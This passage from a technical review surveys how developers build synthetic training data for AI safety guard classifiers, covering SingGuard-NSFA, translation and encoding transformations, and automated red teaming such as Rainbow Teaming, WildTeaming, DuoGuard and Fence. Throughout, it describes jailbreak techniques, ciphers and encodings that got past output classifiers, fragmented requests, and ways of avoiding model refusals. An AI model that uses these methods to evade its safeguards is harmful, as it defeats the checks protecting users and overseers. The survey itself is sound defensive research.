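SingGuard-NSFA, released in 2026 by the security laboratory of the Chinese company Ant Group, is the most ambitious attempt to combine generators. It protects AI agents, which are models that act through tools such as email, databases and the command line. "NSFA" stands for "not secure for agents". The guard screens for attempts to hijack an agent, steal data, obtain malicious code, misuse tools or waste computing power. It does not cover violence, drugs or sexual content.

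The developers divided these threats into 185 variants, 160 for user requests and 25 for the agent's answers. Every generator receives the definition of a variant and writes pairs, each with one risky example and one hard negative. If the threat is wasted computing power, for example, the risky request might ask for a million decimal places of pi and the harmless one for the first hundred. The developers prompt the generator to imitate real attackers and real users, vary style and situation, and leave out any pair in which the difference between the two examples is unclear.

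In the first, seed-free round, the generators see only the definition. With 74 generators and 160 variants, this round uses up to 11,840 prompts for user requests and another 1,850 for answers. A checking model, Qwen3.5-122B, then labels each example independently, and the pipeline discards any example where its label differs from the generator's. The pipeline also removes near-duplicates separately within the risky and the harmless examples, so that both halves of a risky-harmless pair can survive.

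In the second round, the developers take at most one surviving risky example per variant from each generator and show it to all the generators, which write new pairs modelled on it. The new pairs therefore reflect the habits of 73 models besides the one that wrote the original. For user requests alone, this could take about 876,000 prompts and produce millions of examples. The developers keep about 1,000 per variant, split as evenly as possible among the generators, and check them in the same way as before.

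After the examples are translated into 132 other languages, a larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, labels everything again, and the pipeline drops any example where it disagrees with the earlier label. Just over 1.2 million examples remain.

Judging by the published counts, the developers still seem to lose risky examples to refusals or something similar. The generators write equal numbers of risky and harmless examples, but in the seed-free data for answers, 21,632 risky examples and 32,154 harmless ones remained, a ratio of about two to three. For user requests, the ratio was much closer to even, at 224,097 to 260,765. An answer has to contain the dangerous command or code itself, so generators may refuse or soften it more often. Duplicates and disputed labels could also explain part of the gap.

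Many of the 74 models are also related, so they provide less variety than 74 independent models would. Thirty belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, and many of the others are successive versions of one model, such as nine from DeepSeek. Only two come from American companies. Both checking models are also Qwen models, and if they fail to recognise an attack, the pipeline discards it, no matter how many other generators wrote it.

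The developers trained four guards on this data, starting from base versions of Qwen3.5. Each guard can write out an analysis before its verdict, which takes 3.6 to 7.2 seconds, or small classifiers can read its internal state and return a score in about 50 milliseconds. On user requests, F1 is at most 1.3 points lower with the fast method.

On the developers' own test of user requests, the largest guard reached an F1 score of 97.0 with written analysis. The best competitor, a guard made for agents, reached 84.8. On answers, the largest guard scored 98.3 and the best competitor, IBM's Granite Guardian 4.1, scored 91.3. General content guards did much worse on user requests, with Granite Guardian 4.1 at 75.4, Nvidia's Nemotron Guard v3 at 74.1 and Qwen3Guard at 64.3. Their developers built them mainly for other kinds of harm, so these figures reflect a difference in purpose as well as in data.

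The developers acknowledge that their own tests may overstate the guard's performance, because the same team designed the threat list, the training data and the tests. Seven models decided the test labels by majority vote, and six of them also wrote training data. A third test partly avoids this problem by using 562 examples from five public collections on agent security, translated into many languages. The largest guard scored 91.3 on this test, and the best competitor scored 84.7.

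The third result has a serious weakness that its F1 score doesn't show. The guard caught 97.6% of the risky items, but only 85.8% of its flags were correct. The test contains 1,120 harmless items, so the guard must have flagged about 375 of them, a false-positive rate of roughly one third. The same calculation gives about 4% on the developers' own test of user requests. The harmless items in the third test come from collections of attacks and probably look more suspicious than ordinary traffic. Even so, the hard negatives in the training data did not prepare the guard well for hard negatives that other people had collected.

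An experiment on Llama Guard 3 provides the best evidence for the data itself. The developers left that guard unchanged and trained small classifiers on its internal state, using SingGuard's data. Its F1 score on user requests rose from 67.7 to 85.2, and its recall from 52.5% to 94.1%. On the outside collections, it gained only three points. The data therefore also helps another company's guard, but much of the benefit appears on tests built from the same list of threats as the data.

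### Whether variety among generators helps

SingGuard's developers expected varied generators to cover more kinds of attack, but they never tested this separately. One of their experiments compares seed-free with seeded data, but both come from all 74 generators. On user requests, the largest guard had an F1 score of 96.7 with seed-free data, 96.6 with seeded data and 97.0 with both. The combined dataset was about twice as large, so even that small gain may have come from the amount of data. Their other two experiments concern the small classifiers.

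Lee and colleagues compared individual generators but never mixed them, and Rao and colleagues did not report how using one answer-writing model compared with using eight. So none of these projects isolates the effect of variety among generators. A suitable experiment would train the same guard on equal amounts of data from one, five and 74 generators, with the same checks, and test it on attacks from other sources.

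Developers can also get more variety out of a single model. HarmAug used only Gemma to write its instructions, but included examples from WildGuard's data in each request. Adding the instructions to the training set raised the number of topic clusters a sorting program found there from 65 to 332. Further requests to Gemma brought diminishing gains, which Lee and colleagues attribute to repetition.

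*BARRED* addresses repetition through the prompt. A model first lists the ways in which cases under a rule can differ. For each of these dimensions, the model then proposes a range of possibilities instead of its single most typical answer, and the program picks from them at random. For example, one rule required a customer-service bot to react when a user sends the same message three times. A dimension for this rule might be small changes of wording that reverse the meaning of a message.

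A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters correctly judged 48% of human-curated dialogues for that rule before training on the generated data and 93% afterwards. In further experiments, the developers found that both the dimensions and the label checking were essential to this result. A safety-trained model would not usually refuse to write about the rules they tested, such as not revealing an employee's location, so the method may solve the problem of repetition but not that of refusals.

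### Choices for frontier developers and open projects

For a frontier developer, a helpful-only version of the guarded model is the best main generator, at least for dangerous technical subjects. It has the necessary knowledge and rarely refuses, and the hazardous text never leaves the company. This recommendation is based on these practical advantages, because no one has published a direct comparison with another strong generator on such a subject.

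Other models could still be useful for the harmless half of the data. Models rarely refuse questions about school chemistry or the history of arms control, and using several models might make these questions more varied. If the developer also wants harmful examples from outside models, it can run open-weight ones on its own computers. The data would then at least be less limited by what one model leaves out, although different models can share mistakes.

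For general harms, an open project without a helpful-only model can reasonably use an open-weight model and avoid refusals by prefilling the reply, choosing a base model or fine-tuning a little. Prefilling requires control over the start of the reply, which a rented model may not allow. HarmAug's results suggest that the generator doesn't need to be large if a competent guard labels its output.

WildGuard's results also support adding real conversations from public collections, even if only a few thousand. This is probably a better first step than adding dozens of generators, because removing the real conversations made the classifier measurably worse, while the benefit of more generators is untested.

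Subjects such as chemical and biological weapons are harder for an open project to cover. A small open model may not know enough to write realistic answers, and the project may have no experts to notice the errors. Publishing the data is also risky. Rao and colleagues planned to put their dataset behind a terms-of-use agreement because the data could help people create harmful content. An attacker could also search a public training set for the kinds of requests it leaves out.

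## Translating, paraphrasing and encoding the examples

Most synthetic examples start as plain requests, so developers then disguise many of them. Sharma and colleagues translated and paraphrased examples, imitated known jailbreaks, varied the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation), and combined these methods. They call such rewritings transformations, and they transformed answers as well as prompts because a jailbreak can also make the guarded model disguise its answer. Other developers add text encodings and deliberate misspellings.

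### What a program can do and what needs a model

Some transformations follow a fixed table. Base64, for example, converts any text into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols, and anyone can convert it back. A program can encode a million examples this way with very little compute, and the labels stay correct because the content of the messages doesn't change.

Translating and paraphrasing the examples requires a model, which may refuse, soften the request or change its aim. Suppose a model takes a request the shop forbids, for Ana Petrov's address, and paraphrases it as "Did Ana Petrov's order arrive?" The paraphrase is no longer a request for the address, but it is still labeled "harmful".

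| Transformation | What carries it out | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding, swapped letters, changed capitals | A program, exactly | Attackers use a slightly different version |
| Known jailbreak template | A program inserts the request | The guarded model may misunderstand the request |
| Changed system prompt | A program inserts a stored one, or a model writes a new one | The new instructions may make the request legitimate |
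| Translation | A translation model | Mistranslation, refusal or missing local context |
| Paraphrase or change of style | A language model | The request becomes milder or changes its aim |

Sharma and colleagues checked whether a disguised test prompt had kept its meaning by giving the plain and disguised versions to a helpful-only model. They discarded the disguised version if the two answers did not overlap enough. A developer could check training examples in the same way, but would have to generate an answer to each one. The check also discards any disguise that the helpful-only model cannot decode, even though a more capable guarded model might decode it later.

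Even an exact transformation can leave a gap in what a guard learns. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) describes a 0.6-billion-parameter guard for Russian and English. One of the guard's eight training transformations imitates Russian typed with the keyboard set to English. In an early version, the program that prepared the training data turned five Russian letters into punctuation marks, while the program that prepared the test left them unchanged. The guard missed 67.5% of harmful requests in this form. After the developers matched the two programs and rebalanced the disguised examples, it missed 12.5%. They made both changes before measuring again, so the mismatch may not account for the whole difference. Still, the guard may have learned one table of substitutions rather than how to read garbled Russian in general.

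### How many combinations there are

Attackers also combine transformations, for instance by translating a request and then encoding it. If a developer has *n* transformations and applies up to three different ones in a row, the number of ordered combinations is *n* + *n*(*n* − 1) + *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2). For 20 transformations, this gives 20 + 380 + 6,840 = 7,240.

A training set of 100,000 examples then has about 14 for each combination. Those 14 have to include both harmful and harmless examples and cover every topic in the constitution. A developer would need more than 21 million examples to have one from each of HaloGuard's 2,940 subcategories in every combination.

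If an attacker invents a twenty-first transformation, the formula gives 8,421 combinations, including 1,181 new ones that have no examples in the training set. The attacker can use the new transformation alone, before or after any of the other 20 (40 pairs), or in any position with two of the others (1,140 triples).

Not every combination is useful. For example, translation should come before Base64 encoding, because a translator can do little with encoded text. But the formula also counts translation only once, although it covers dozens of languages, and a simple cipher may have many keys. Either way, there are too many combinations for a guard to memorise. It has to learn the transformations separately and handle mixtures it has never seen, which is easier if its base model can already read French or Base64.

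### Whether more transformations help

Sharma and colleagues tested this by training classifiers on data with different numbers of transformations. They compared detection rates at a fixed false-positive rate, so a classifier could not score higher just by flagging anything strange. Detection rates generally rose with the number of transformations.

The experiment's classifiers covered only chemical weapons, and the researchers trained them on a quarter of their full data. The gain might differ with the full training set, which has more examples of each combination. The test attacks were machine-written prompts aimed at ten questions, and some used transformations that also appeared in training. The researchers did not publish the full list of transformations, so other developers cannot tell which ones helped most.

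Oblakov and colleagues found that a smaller guard had a trade-off between catching disguised harmful requests and not flagging disguised harmless ones. They added data in six rounds and also tried a different training objective, but improving one tended to worsen the other. They kept the guard the same size throughout, so they could not tell whether the data or the model was limiting its performance.

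Oblakov and colleagues' comparison with other guards suggests that their guard's small size was at least part of the problem. On disguised Russian requests, it had an F1 score of 0.85, against 0.81 for the Qwen3Guard model of the same size. But the Qwen3Guard models with 4 and 8 billion parameters scored 0.88 and 0.89, even though Oblakov and colleagues had written the test and used it while developing their own guard.

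### Why harmless examples need the same disguises

Suppose the shop's developer translates 1,000 forbidden requests into Polish but leaves all the harmless questions in English. Every Polish example in the training set is then harmful. The guard can classify these examples correctly by recognising Polish, without learning what an address is, and will later block customers who ask in Polish about a lamp.

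The remedy is to transform harmful and harmless examples in the same proportions. For each form *f*, the share of harmful examples should equal the share in the whole training set, that is, P(harmful | *f*) = P(harmful). The form then carries no information about the label, so the guard has to use the meaning.

Balancing harmful and harmless examples is harder for combinations, because each has few examples. If a developer chose the labels of 14 examples at random, with equal chances, at least ten would have the same label about 18% of the time. Among 7,240 combinations, about 1,300 would have a mix that lopsided. A developer can avoid this by applying each combination to a matched pair of examples, one harmful and one harmless.

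Sharma and colleagues included both harmful and harmless transformed examples in the data for their prototype. Oblakov and colleagues also applied all eight of their transformations to both kinds, and where possible paired each harmful example with a harmless one from the same field, such as drugs and pharmacology.

Their guard still raised more false alarms on disguised text. On a set of plain requests, it flagged 5.3% of the harmless ones and missed 4.1% of the harmful ones. When the developers disguised the same requests in eight ways, five of which had appeared in the guard's training data, it flagged 13.9% and missed 12.3%. The keyboard disguise caused the most false alarms, at 26.2%. The developers did not train a version with only the harmful examples disguised, so nobody knows how many false alarms the balanced data prevented.

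### Anthropic's rule against ciphers

In one deliberate exception to this principle, Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic trained their input classifier to block any attempt to teach the guarded model a cipher, a new language or another form of encryption, whatever the message is about. They also instructed the classifier, in its prompt, to flag conversations that are too garbled to understand.

The rule compensates for the output classifier never seeing the prompt. If a user and the shop's assistant agree to call each street by the name of a flower, the output classifier cannot recognise "number 12, Tulip" as an address. More transformed training data won't solve this, because users can invent a new code in every conversation and the key is only in the prompt. The input classifier therefore has to stop the conversation when the user sets up the code. Base64 is less of a problem, since a guard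 can decode it without the prompt, as Cunningham and colleagues point out.

The rule can also block honest users, such as a student with a homework exercise on ciphers, a puzzle designer, a novelist inventing a language, or a linguist teaching the model words from a little-known language. Sharma and colleagues do not report a false-positive rate for such users, and readers can't infer one from the overall rate. If one conversation in 2,000 sets up a code for an innocent reason and the guard blocks all of them, the refusal rate rises by only 0.05 percentage points. That is well within the 0.38-point increase the researchers measured on real traffic, yet none of these users could do their task.

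This trade-off is probably reasonable for a guard against chemical weapons, because few people need private codes and a single leaked answer could do great harm. It would be harder to justify for a guard against insults.

The rule did not fully solve the problem. According to Anthropic's announcement, ciphers and encodings that got past the output classifier were among the most successful strategies in a public demonstration in February 2025.

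An exchange classifier receives both the code and the coded answer, so it could in principle judge the conversation by its content and allow innocent ciphers. Cunningham and colleagues instead used their input classifier as the exchange classifier without special training, which suggests that they kept the rule against ciphers. Blocking ciphers also unexpectedly helped against attackers who scatter a request in fragments for the guarded model to put back together, because the result often resembles a cipher.

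### Guards trained on machine translation

Developers also translate training data to protect people who don't write in English, because a guard trained in one language can fail badly in another. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) reports results on RTP-LX, a multilingual collection of toxic prompts. WildGuard, which was developed in English, had an F1 score of 93.9 in English, 80.3 in Spanish, 52.9 in Korean and 17.3 in Arabic. The largest Qwen3Guard model scored about 91 in English and 88 in Arabic. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the Qwen team translated its data into 15 additional languages with its own translation model. The team checked the translations by searching for mixed languages, having a model judge them and reviewing random samples by hand. The two guards also started from different base models, so translated data may explain only part of the difference in scores.

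*PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard for 17 languages, including Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Polish and Thai. Of its 1.91 million training examples, about 0.43 million come from real conversations with chatbots. The other 1.47 million are WildGuard's training set and its machine translations, which matches 86,759 items in each of 17 languages. Translation added no new kinds of request, so any kind of attack missing from WildGuard's data is also missing from its translations, and the guard can fail to catch it in every language.

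The researchers used two open translation models and copied the labels from the English originals. Three people then checked each of 50 examples per language, rating the translations 81 out of 100 on average. To test whether the labels still held after translation, the researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement between the majority label for the English text and the one for its translation averaged 0.94, with a low of 0.76 for Japanese. But agreement among the raters about whether a text was harmful was only 0.46. For most of these languages, translation probably caused less label noise than disagreement about what counts as harmful.

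Translation quality depends heavily on the translator. In a trial of two models on 1,725 prompts, GPT-4o judged 1,691 Hindi translations to be bad from one model, which does not support Hindi, and 69 from the other. Long answers were harder to translate than prompts. The better model for French translated 1,499 prompts entirely correctly but only 481 answers, though it made serious errors in just 81 answers.

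Kumar and colleagues removed bad translations from the training data for two versions of their guard, one built on a Qwen model and one on a Mistral model. The Qwen version got worse on most tests, while the Mistral version improved. They suspect that bad translations resemble the untidy text in some benchmarks, but they ran each test only once, so the evidence is weak either way.

The finished guard narrowed the gap between languages. On one benchmark, its F1 score was 87.9 in English, 83.0 on translated prompts and 85.1 on prompts that mix languages. MD Judge, an open guard trained mostly on English data, scored 83.0, 42.5 and 74.1. On XSafety, another multilingual test, the new guard's score still fell from 72.1 in English to 35.3 in the other languages.

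The translated data helped most on translated tests. The researchers trained three versions of the 7-billion-parameter guard, one on only translated data, one on only real conversations, and one on both.

| Training data | F1, own translated test | F1, other multilingual tests | Recall, collection of toxicity and safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated | 84.95 | 74.56 | 79.79 |
| Real conversations | 64.69 | 74.63 | 82.26 |
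| Both | 83.79 | 74.88 | 81.27 |

On the outside tests, training on the real conversations worked as well as training on more than three times as many translated examples. The researchers note that the real conversations had an advantage because these tests resemble them. But the smallest guard, with 0.5 billion parameters, did better with translated data, with an F1 score of 70.0 on the other multilingual tests, compared with 65.1 with real conversations.

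### Examples without local context

A correct translation can still contain details that don't fit the country where the guard will be used. If the shop's developer translates English examples into Hindi, the customers in them still have English names and order Christmas presents. This matters more for a guard against hate speech, because insults and stereotypes differ between countries, and translating foreign examples doesn't add the local ones.

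*CultureGuard* (Joshi, Paul and colleagues, 2025) describes Nvidia's attempt to adapt examples before translating them. One model picks out the examples tied to a particular culture, such as a request for jokes about an ethnic group, but not a question about robbing a house. A second model rewrites each one in English for the target culture. Four models then vote on the label, and the pipeline drops the example if the vote differs from the original label. Google Translate translates the rest into eight languages. The researchers chose the rewriting model, and preferred Google Translate to language models, partly because neither refuses harmful text.

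Next, the pipeline translates every example back into English and has a guard label it again. If the label has changed, the pipeline discards the example. This catches translations that turned a harmful request into a harmless one, but it also discards good translations when the error occurs in translating them back. The guard needs to understand only English.

Adapting the examples raised the guard's average score over eight tests slightly, from 81.7 with plain translations to 82.8. The gain was larger on PolyGuard's test prompts (74.9 to 78.9) than on the prompts in the developers' own test, which they had adapted to local cultures (84.8 to 85.6). Some of the rewriting was superficial, and the rewriting model sometimes returned the text unchanged, so good adaptation may help more than these scores suggest. Joshi and colleagues also found that training on four or more varied languages clearly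 improved a guard's performance in languages it had not seen.

Other evidence also suggests that wording is the smaller problem. In *MrGuard* (2025), native speakers scored model-written translations from 0 to 2, where 2 means that both the label and the meaning survived. The averages ranged from 1.75 to 1.98, though only one volunteer checked each language. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) reports that the quality of translated jailbreak prompts explained only about 1% of the variation in the safety gap between languages. The researchers then looked for cultural causes, such as ideas unfamiliar to speakers of the target language, or a framing that keeps its meaning but loses its hostile intent.

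*PL-Guard* (2025), which presents a safety benchmark for Polish, likewise warns that machine-translated data may miss the nuances of a language. Translated tests can hide this weakness because they lack the same local material that the training data lacks. *CREST* (2025) used machine translation to both train and test a guard for languages with little training data, and the guard did worse on a benchmark of naturally collected cultural examples.

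## Prompting a model to invent new attacks

In automated red teaming, a model writes an attack, the developer runs it against a target, and a judge, usually another model, decides whether the target gave prohibited help. The developer keeps only the attacks that succeed. When transforming an existing example, by contrast, the developer chooses how to disguise it in advance and keeps the result as long as the meaning stays the same. The target in red teaming can be the guarded model alone or the whole system with its guard. If it is the whole system, every successful attack is an example that the guard missed.

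Suppose the shop's developer attacks the assistant and its guard together. A model might write a conversation in which a customer asks about delivery times in several streets and slowly narrows them down to one house. The developer keeps the conversation as a harmful training example if the assistant reveals where Ana Petrov lives, and otherwise discards it, however clever the attack looks.

Successful attacks become rarer as the guard improves. The developer needs about 50 attempts per success when 2% of attempts succeed, and about 200 when 0.5% do.

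### Where the method comes from

Perez, Huang, Song and colleagues (2022) introduced the approach in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. They attacked a chatbot based on DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model Gopher and used a classifier to detect offensive replies. They first asked a language model to write questions, and 3.7% of the half a million questions drew an offensive reply. They then put successful questions into the prompt as examples, fine-tuned the question-writing model on them, and trained it by reinforcement learning to write questions that drew offensive replies.

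Reinforcement learning raised the rate to over 40% in its most successful setting. But 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible worked well. A guard trained on these questions would have learned little about other attacks. Later methods differ mainly in how they prevent this kind of repetition and how they check that a success is real.

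### Anthropic's procedure

Sharma and colleagues adapted the approach to produce long attacks with several turns. They gave a helpful-only model descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and asked it for new attacks, using forbidden questions from the data they had already generated from the constitution. To make the attacks long and complex enough, they had the model first outline a conversation as a series of stages, each covering a whole turn or part of one, and then write out each stage.

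Next, they run the attack against the target. Helpful-only models check whether the answer is a refusal and whether it is harmful under a specific definition. If it is harmful and not a refusal, the attack goes into a pool, from which the program draws examples for later prompts.

When the researchers trained guards on every attack that passed, the guards blocked too many harmless prompts. Many of the attacks had drawn a response that sounded harmful but did not answer the forbidden question. An attack on the shop's assistant might hide the request for an address in a long story about couriers, for example, and the assistant might explain how couriers plan their routes. If a lenient judge counts this as a success, the guard learns to flag talk about delivery routes. Sharma and colleagues found that these loosely relevant attacks also lowered the guards' performance in automated tests.

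Even when a judge is usually right, most of the attacks it accepts as successful can be failures. Suppose 200 of 10,000 attacks succeed, and the judge accepts 90% of these but also 5% of the failures. It then accepts 180 successes and 490 failures, so only 27% of the accepted attacks actually succeeded. This share falls as the guard improves, because fewer attacks succeed while the judge still wrongly accepts about as many failures.

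The researchers therefore added a second filter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet receives the original question, a helpful-only model's answer to it and the answer the attack obtained, and decides whether the two answers overlap enough in main ideas, depth, accuracy, completeness and focus. If this filter had the same error rates as the judge in the example, and its errors were independent of the judge's, it would keep 162 real successes and about 25 false ones, so 87% of the data would be real. In practice, the two models may well misjudge the same answers.

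The second filter probably also removes some useful examples. An attacker who collects information in small pieces over several conversations never gets one answer that covers enough of the reference, so the filter would reject each conversation. The guard's training data would then contain few examples of this strategy.

All the examples from this procedure are harmful, so the researchers balanced them with a nearly equal number of harmless conversations about harmful topics. Together, the attacks and these conversations generally made up less than 2% of the training samples. But the harmless conversations contain general questions, such as how civilians can protect themselves from chemical weapons, and the researchers do not describe writing them in the style of jailbreaks. The guard may therefore still treat an elaborate staged conversation as a sign of harm.

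Sharma and colleagues report that the red-teaming data improved the guards in their prototype, which human attackers then tested, but they give no figure. They left this data out of the later chemical-weapons system because the harmless half of the data was too close to what the constitution forbids. That system still did well against machine-written jailbreak prompts. They don't report training it on the attacks with different harmless examples, so the attacks themselves might have improved it.

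### Searching for variety as well as success

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy, Lupu and colleagues, 2024) describes a search that keeps successful attacks of many kinds. The researchers draw up a grid that crosses ten types of harm with ten attack styles, such as role play, slang and misspelling. Each of the 100 cells holds at most one prompt, the most effective found so far for that combination.

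At each step, the program picks a prompt from the grid and a cell to aim for. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit that cell's type of harm and style, and the program discards the result if it is too similar to the original. The target answers the new prompt, and a judge compares this answer with the target's answer to the cell's current prompt. The cell keeps whichever prompt drew the more harmful answer. A slang prompt about theft competes only with other slang prompts about theft, so one effective trick cannot take over the whole collection as it did in the earlier experiment.

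More than 90% of the prompts in the final grids succeeded against every model the researchers tested. They then fine-tuned a version of Llama 2 to refuse such prompts. On further prompts from the same kind of search, the success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%. But 39% of the prompts from a new search against the fine-tuned model succeeded. A model can refuse nearly all stored attacks and still have weaknesses that a new search finds quickly, even when the search uses the same ten styles. The same caution applies to guard classifiers, although this experiment trained the model itself and not a separate guard.

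To get varied attacks, Jiang, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WildTeaming at Scale*, had GPT-4 pick out the jailbreak tactics that users had tried in public collections of chatbot conversations, and grouped similar tactics into about 5,700 clusters. A language model then rewrites a plain harmful request using several of these tactics at once. The researchers report that this method, WildTeaming, finds up to 4.6 times as many different successful attacks as earlier methods.

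Their dataset contains 262,000 prompts with answers. It includes plain harmful requests, harmful requests in jailbreak form, and harmless requests in both forms. Anthropic's balancing set seems to lack harmless requests in jailbreak form.

WildGuard uses WildTeaming to write jailbreak prompts for both training and testing its guard. The guard's better test score after training on WildTeaming prompts therefore mainly shows that it learned to recognise WildTeaming's own attacks.

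### Training the generator against the guard

In *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025) train the generator itself to find the guard's mistakes, whereas the methods described so far change only its prompt or examples. Their guard, DuoGuard, has 0.5 billion parameters and covers English, French, German and Spanish. The generator is an 8-billion-parameter Dolphin model.

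The process starts from about 2.06 million labelled examples from public datasets, 81% of them in English. Each round has four steps:

1. The generator receives a seed example and writes eight new prompts inspired by it, in a chosen language and with the same label.
2. The original, untrained version of the generator rates each new prompt for harm from 1 to 5. Prompts from harmless seeds must score 2 or less and prompts from harmful seeds 3 or more. The program also drops refusals and any prompt that differs from its seed by more than 200 characters.
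3. The current guard classifies the remaining prompts. Those it gets wrong join the training set, and the researchers retrain the guard from scratch.
4. The researchers train the generator on pairs of its own prompts, so that it becomes more likely to write the kind that fooled the guard and less likely to write the kind that did not.

In the mathematical version, the generator's reward for a prompt *x* with correct label *y* is −log *p*(*y* | *x*), where *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability the guard gives to the correct label. The reward is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, and rises to 2.3 when it is 0.1. The guard's training minimises the average of the same quantity. Training also penalises the generator by *β* times a measure of how far it has moved from its original version, which discourages it from producing nonsense.

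Deng and colleagues prove that this game has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone, and that repeated rounds converge to it if *β* is large enough. But a large *β* also keeps the generator close to its original version. Their experiments used a *β* of 0.01, far below what the proof requires, and the published results cover only two rounds after the initial training. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply to the guard they built, although training may still have moved toward the equilibrium.

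Rewarding the generator for the guard's mistakes can also produce wrong labels. If the generator turns a harmful seed into a harmless prompt, and the guard correctly calls it harmless, the program counts this as an error because the prompt still carries the seed's label. The harm rating in the second step is meant to catch such cases, much as Anthropic's overlap filter removes false successes. But the original version of the generator produces this rating, and it may misjudge the same prompts it writes badly.

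DuoGuard's average F1 score on six English benchmarks was 74.9, compared with 63.4 for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3, though results differed widely between benchmarks.

| English benchmark | DuoGuard | Best other guard in the comparison | Its training portion is in DuoGuard's seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTP-LX | 91.7 | 54.6 | No |
| BeaverTails | 86.1 | 72.3 | Yes |
| ToxicChat | 70.1 | 54.0 | Yes |
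| XSTest | 82.3 | 88.8 | No |
| OpenAI's moderation set | 70.8 | 79.0 | No |
| XSafety | 48.5 | 62.3 | No |

DuoGuard won on three benchmarks and lost on three. For two of the wins, its seed data included training examples from the same collection as the benchmark, and the other guards may not have had those examples.

It is unclear how much the game itself contributed. The guard improved substantially in the other three languages after the first round, before the generator had been trained against it, according to the published algorithm. Also, 87% of the new data in that round was non-English. Much of the early gain could therefore have come from adding French, German and Spanish text, or from choosing examples that the guard got wrong. The researchers did not compare the trained generator with an untrained one that wrote the same amount of data.

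The generated data, selected partly using the mistakes of a very small guard, was also useful for training other models. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained on it averaged 75.7 in English, and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, three times the size of the guard, averaged 76.2.

None of this shows that DuoGuard resists jailbreaks, because the six benchmarks test whether a guard recognizes harmful or toxic content and contain few deliberate attacks on a guard. Deng and colleagues note that their method does not address every risk from adversarial attacks.

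### Training the generator against a detector

*Fence*, from JPMorgan Chase, addresses a different fault in generated data. Its developers had real harmless queries from the bank's applications but hardly any real violations, so all the harmful training examples were synthetic, while the harmless ones were real. A guard could separate the two groups by detecting machine-written text instead of learning the rule.

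The method uses three language models. A generator writes violations from a description of the rule and a few real queries. A detector receives one real and one generated text, decides which is which and explains why. An optimiser then rewrites the generator's prompt to remove the features that revealed the text as generated and strengthen those that confused the detector. The design borrows from generative adversarial networks, in which two neural networks train against each other, but here only the generator's prompt changes.

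At first the developers let the detector's instructions change as well. The first revision added that real text was safe and synthetic text was harmful. This was true of the data, so the detector could answer correctly by looking for attacks instead of artificial wording. Its feedback would then probably have pushed the generator towards milder attacks. So the developers kept the detector's original instructions unchanged, which limit it to judging language patterns and similar features.

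The developers tested the method with two small guards based on Google's 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. One had to detect attempts to override the instructions of a search tool for financial reports, and the other had to detect questions outside a help chatbot's subject. Both test sets contained only real queries labelled by people. The developers report macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless queries.

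For the search tool, the guard scored 0.92 when trained on data from the full method and 0.86 when trained on data from a single generation prompt. GPT-5.2 scored 0.73 with instructions alone. For the help chatbot, the guard scored 0.66 with data from the full method and 0.45 with data from the single prompt, and GPT-5.2 also scored 0.45.

The test sets had only 581 and 200 queries, so the full method's advantage of three percentage points in accuracy over the single prompt amounts to about 17 queries on the first and 6 on the second. The chatbot guard was still weak. Its accuracy was 76%, while a guard that never flagged anything would have reached 77%, because 154 of the 200 queries were harmless. Its F1 score was better than that guard's would be, because it caught some of the off-topic questions, but it also raised false alarms.

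The method doesn't reward attacks for working. A generated text can fool the detector completely even if the guard catches it easily or it fails against the chatbot. *Fence* presents the method as a complement to automated red teaming. A developer could sensibly use red teaming to find attacks that work, then use this method to remove the signs that a machine wrote them.

### Whether the methods invent anything

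A new attack can be a new combination of known techniques or a technique nobody has described. These methods are mostly built to produce new combinations.

Anthropic's generator receives descriptions of known techniques, and later prompts also contain attacks that have already succeeded. A model could still depart from these examples, but the prompt does little to encourage this. In Rainbow Teaming, the researchers choose the ten attack styles before the search begins. If a rewriting produced an eleventh style, the grid would have no cell for it, and it could be kept only in a cell assigned to another style. WildTeaming found tactics that researchers hadn't catalogued, but chatbot users had invented them.

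Although DuoGuard's generator learns from its own successes, it is instructed to keep each new prompt in the same domain as the seed, with the same tone and a similar length. The 200-character limit rules out turning a short request into a long staged conversation, so a large family of jailbreaks can hardly appear in the data.

Training on success favours attacks the generator already tends to write because, in the ideal version of the game, the trained generator's probability of writing *x* is proportional to its original probability multiplied by *p*(*y* | *x*)^(−1/*β*). Suppose *β* = 1 and the guard labels one prompt correctly with probability 0.1 and another with probability 0.9. Training makes the first prompt nine times more likely relative to the second than it was originally. Training can't add a prompt whose original probability is zero.

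The generator has to write an attack at least once before training can reward it. Language models rarely give any text a probability of exactly zero, so in principle training could make even a very unusual attack more common. But with eight prompts for each of 2.06 million seeds, a round would produce about 16.5 million prompts, and an attack that the generator writes once in a billion attempts has less than a 2% chance of appearing among them.

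Automated search has found a new style of attack at least once. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou and colleagues (2023) added a string of characters after a harmful request and changed it step by step, guided by calculations inside open models, until the models complied. The resulting strings looked like gibberish that a person would have been unlikely to think of. The search could find them because it did not depend on how plausible a prompt was to a language model. For the same reason, the strings look unlike ordinary text, so a guard can probably learn to recognise them more easily than a harmful request disguised in fluent text.

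Recombination is still valuable for training a guard. Choosing just two of WildTeaming's 5,700 clusters gives more than 16 million pairs, far too many for people to try by hand, and the success test picks out the ones that work. But describing the result as coverage of new attacks is risky. If all the generated attacks draw on the same list of techniques, a guard can do well on thousands of them without having been trained on any technique outside the list.

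A developer could measure invention directly by removing one technique from the generator's instructions and examples and checking whether the search finds it again. The technique would have to be newer than the generator's training data, since otherwise the model might remember it. None of these projects reports such a test. Most of their generators date from 2024 or earlier, and a stronger model with more attempts and more freedom might do better.

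## Labelling the data and training the smaller classifier

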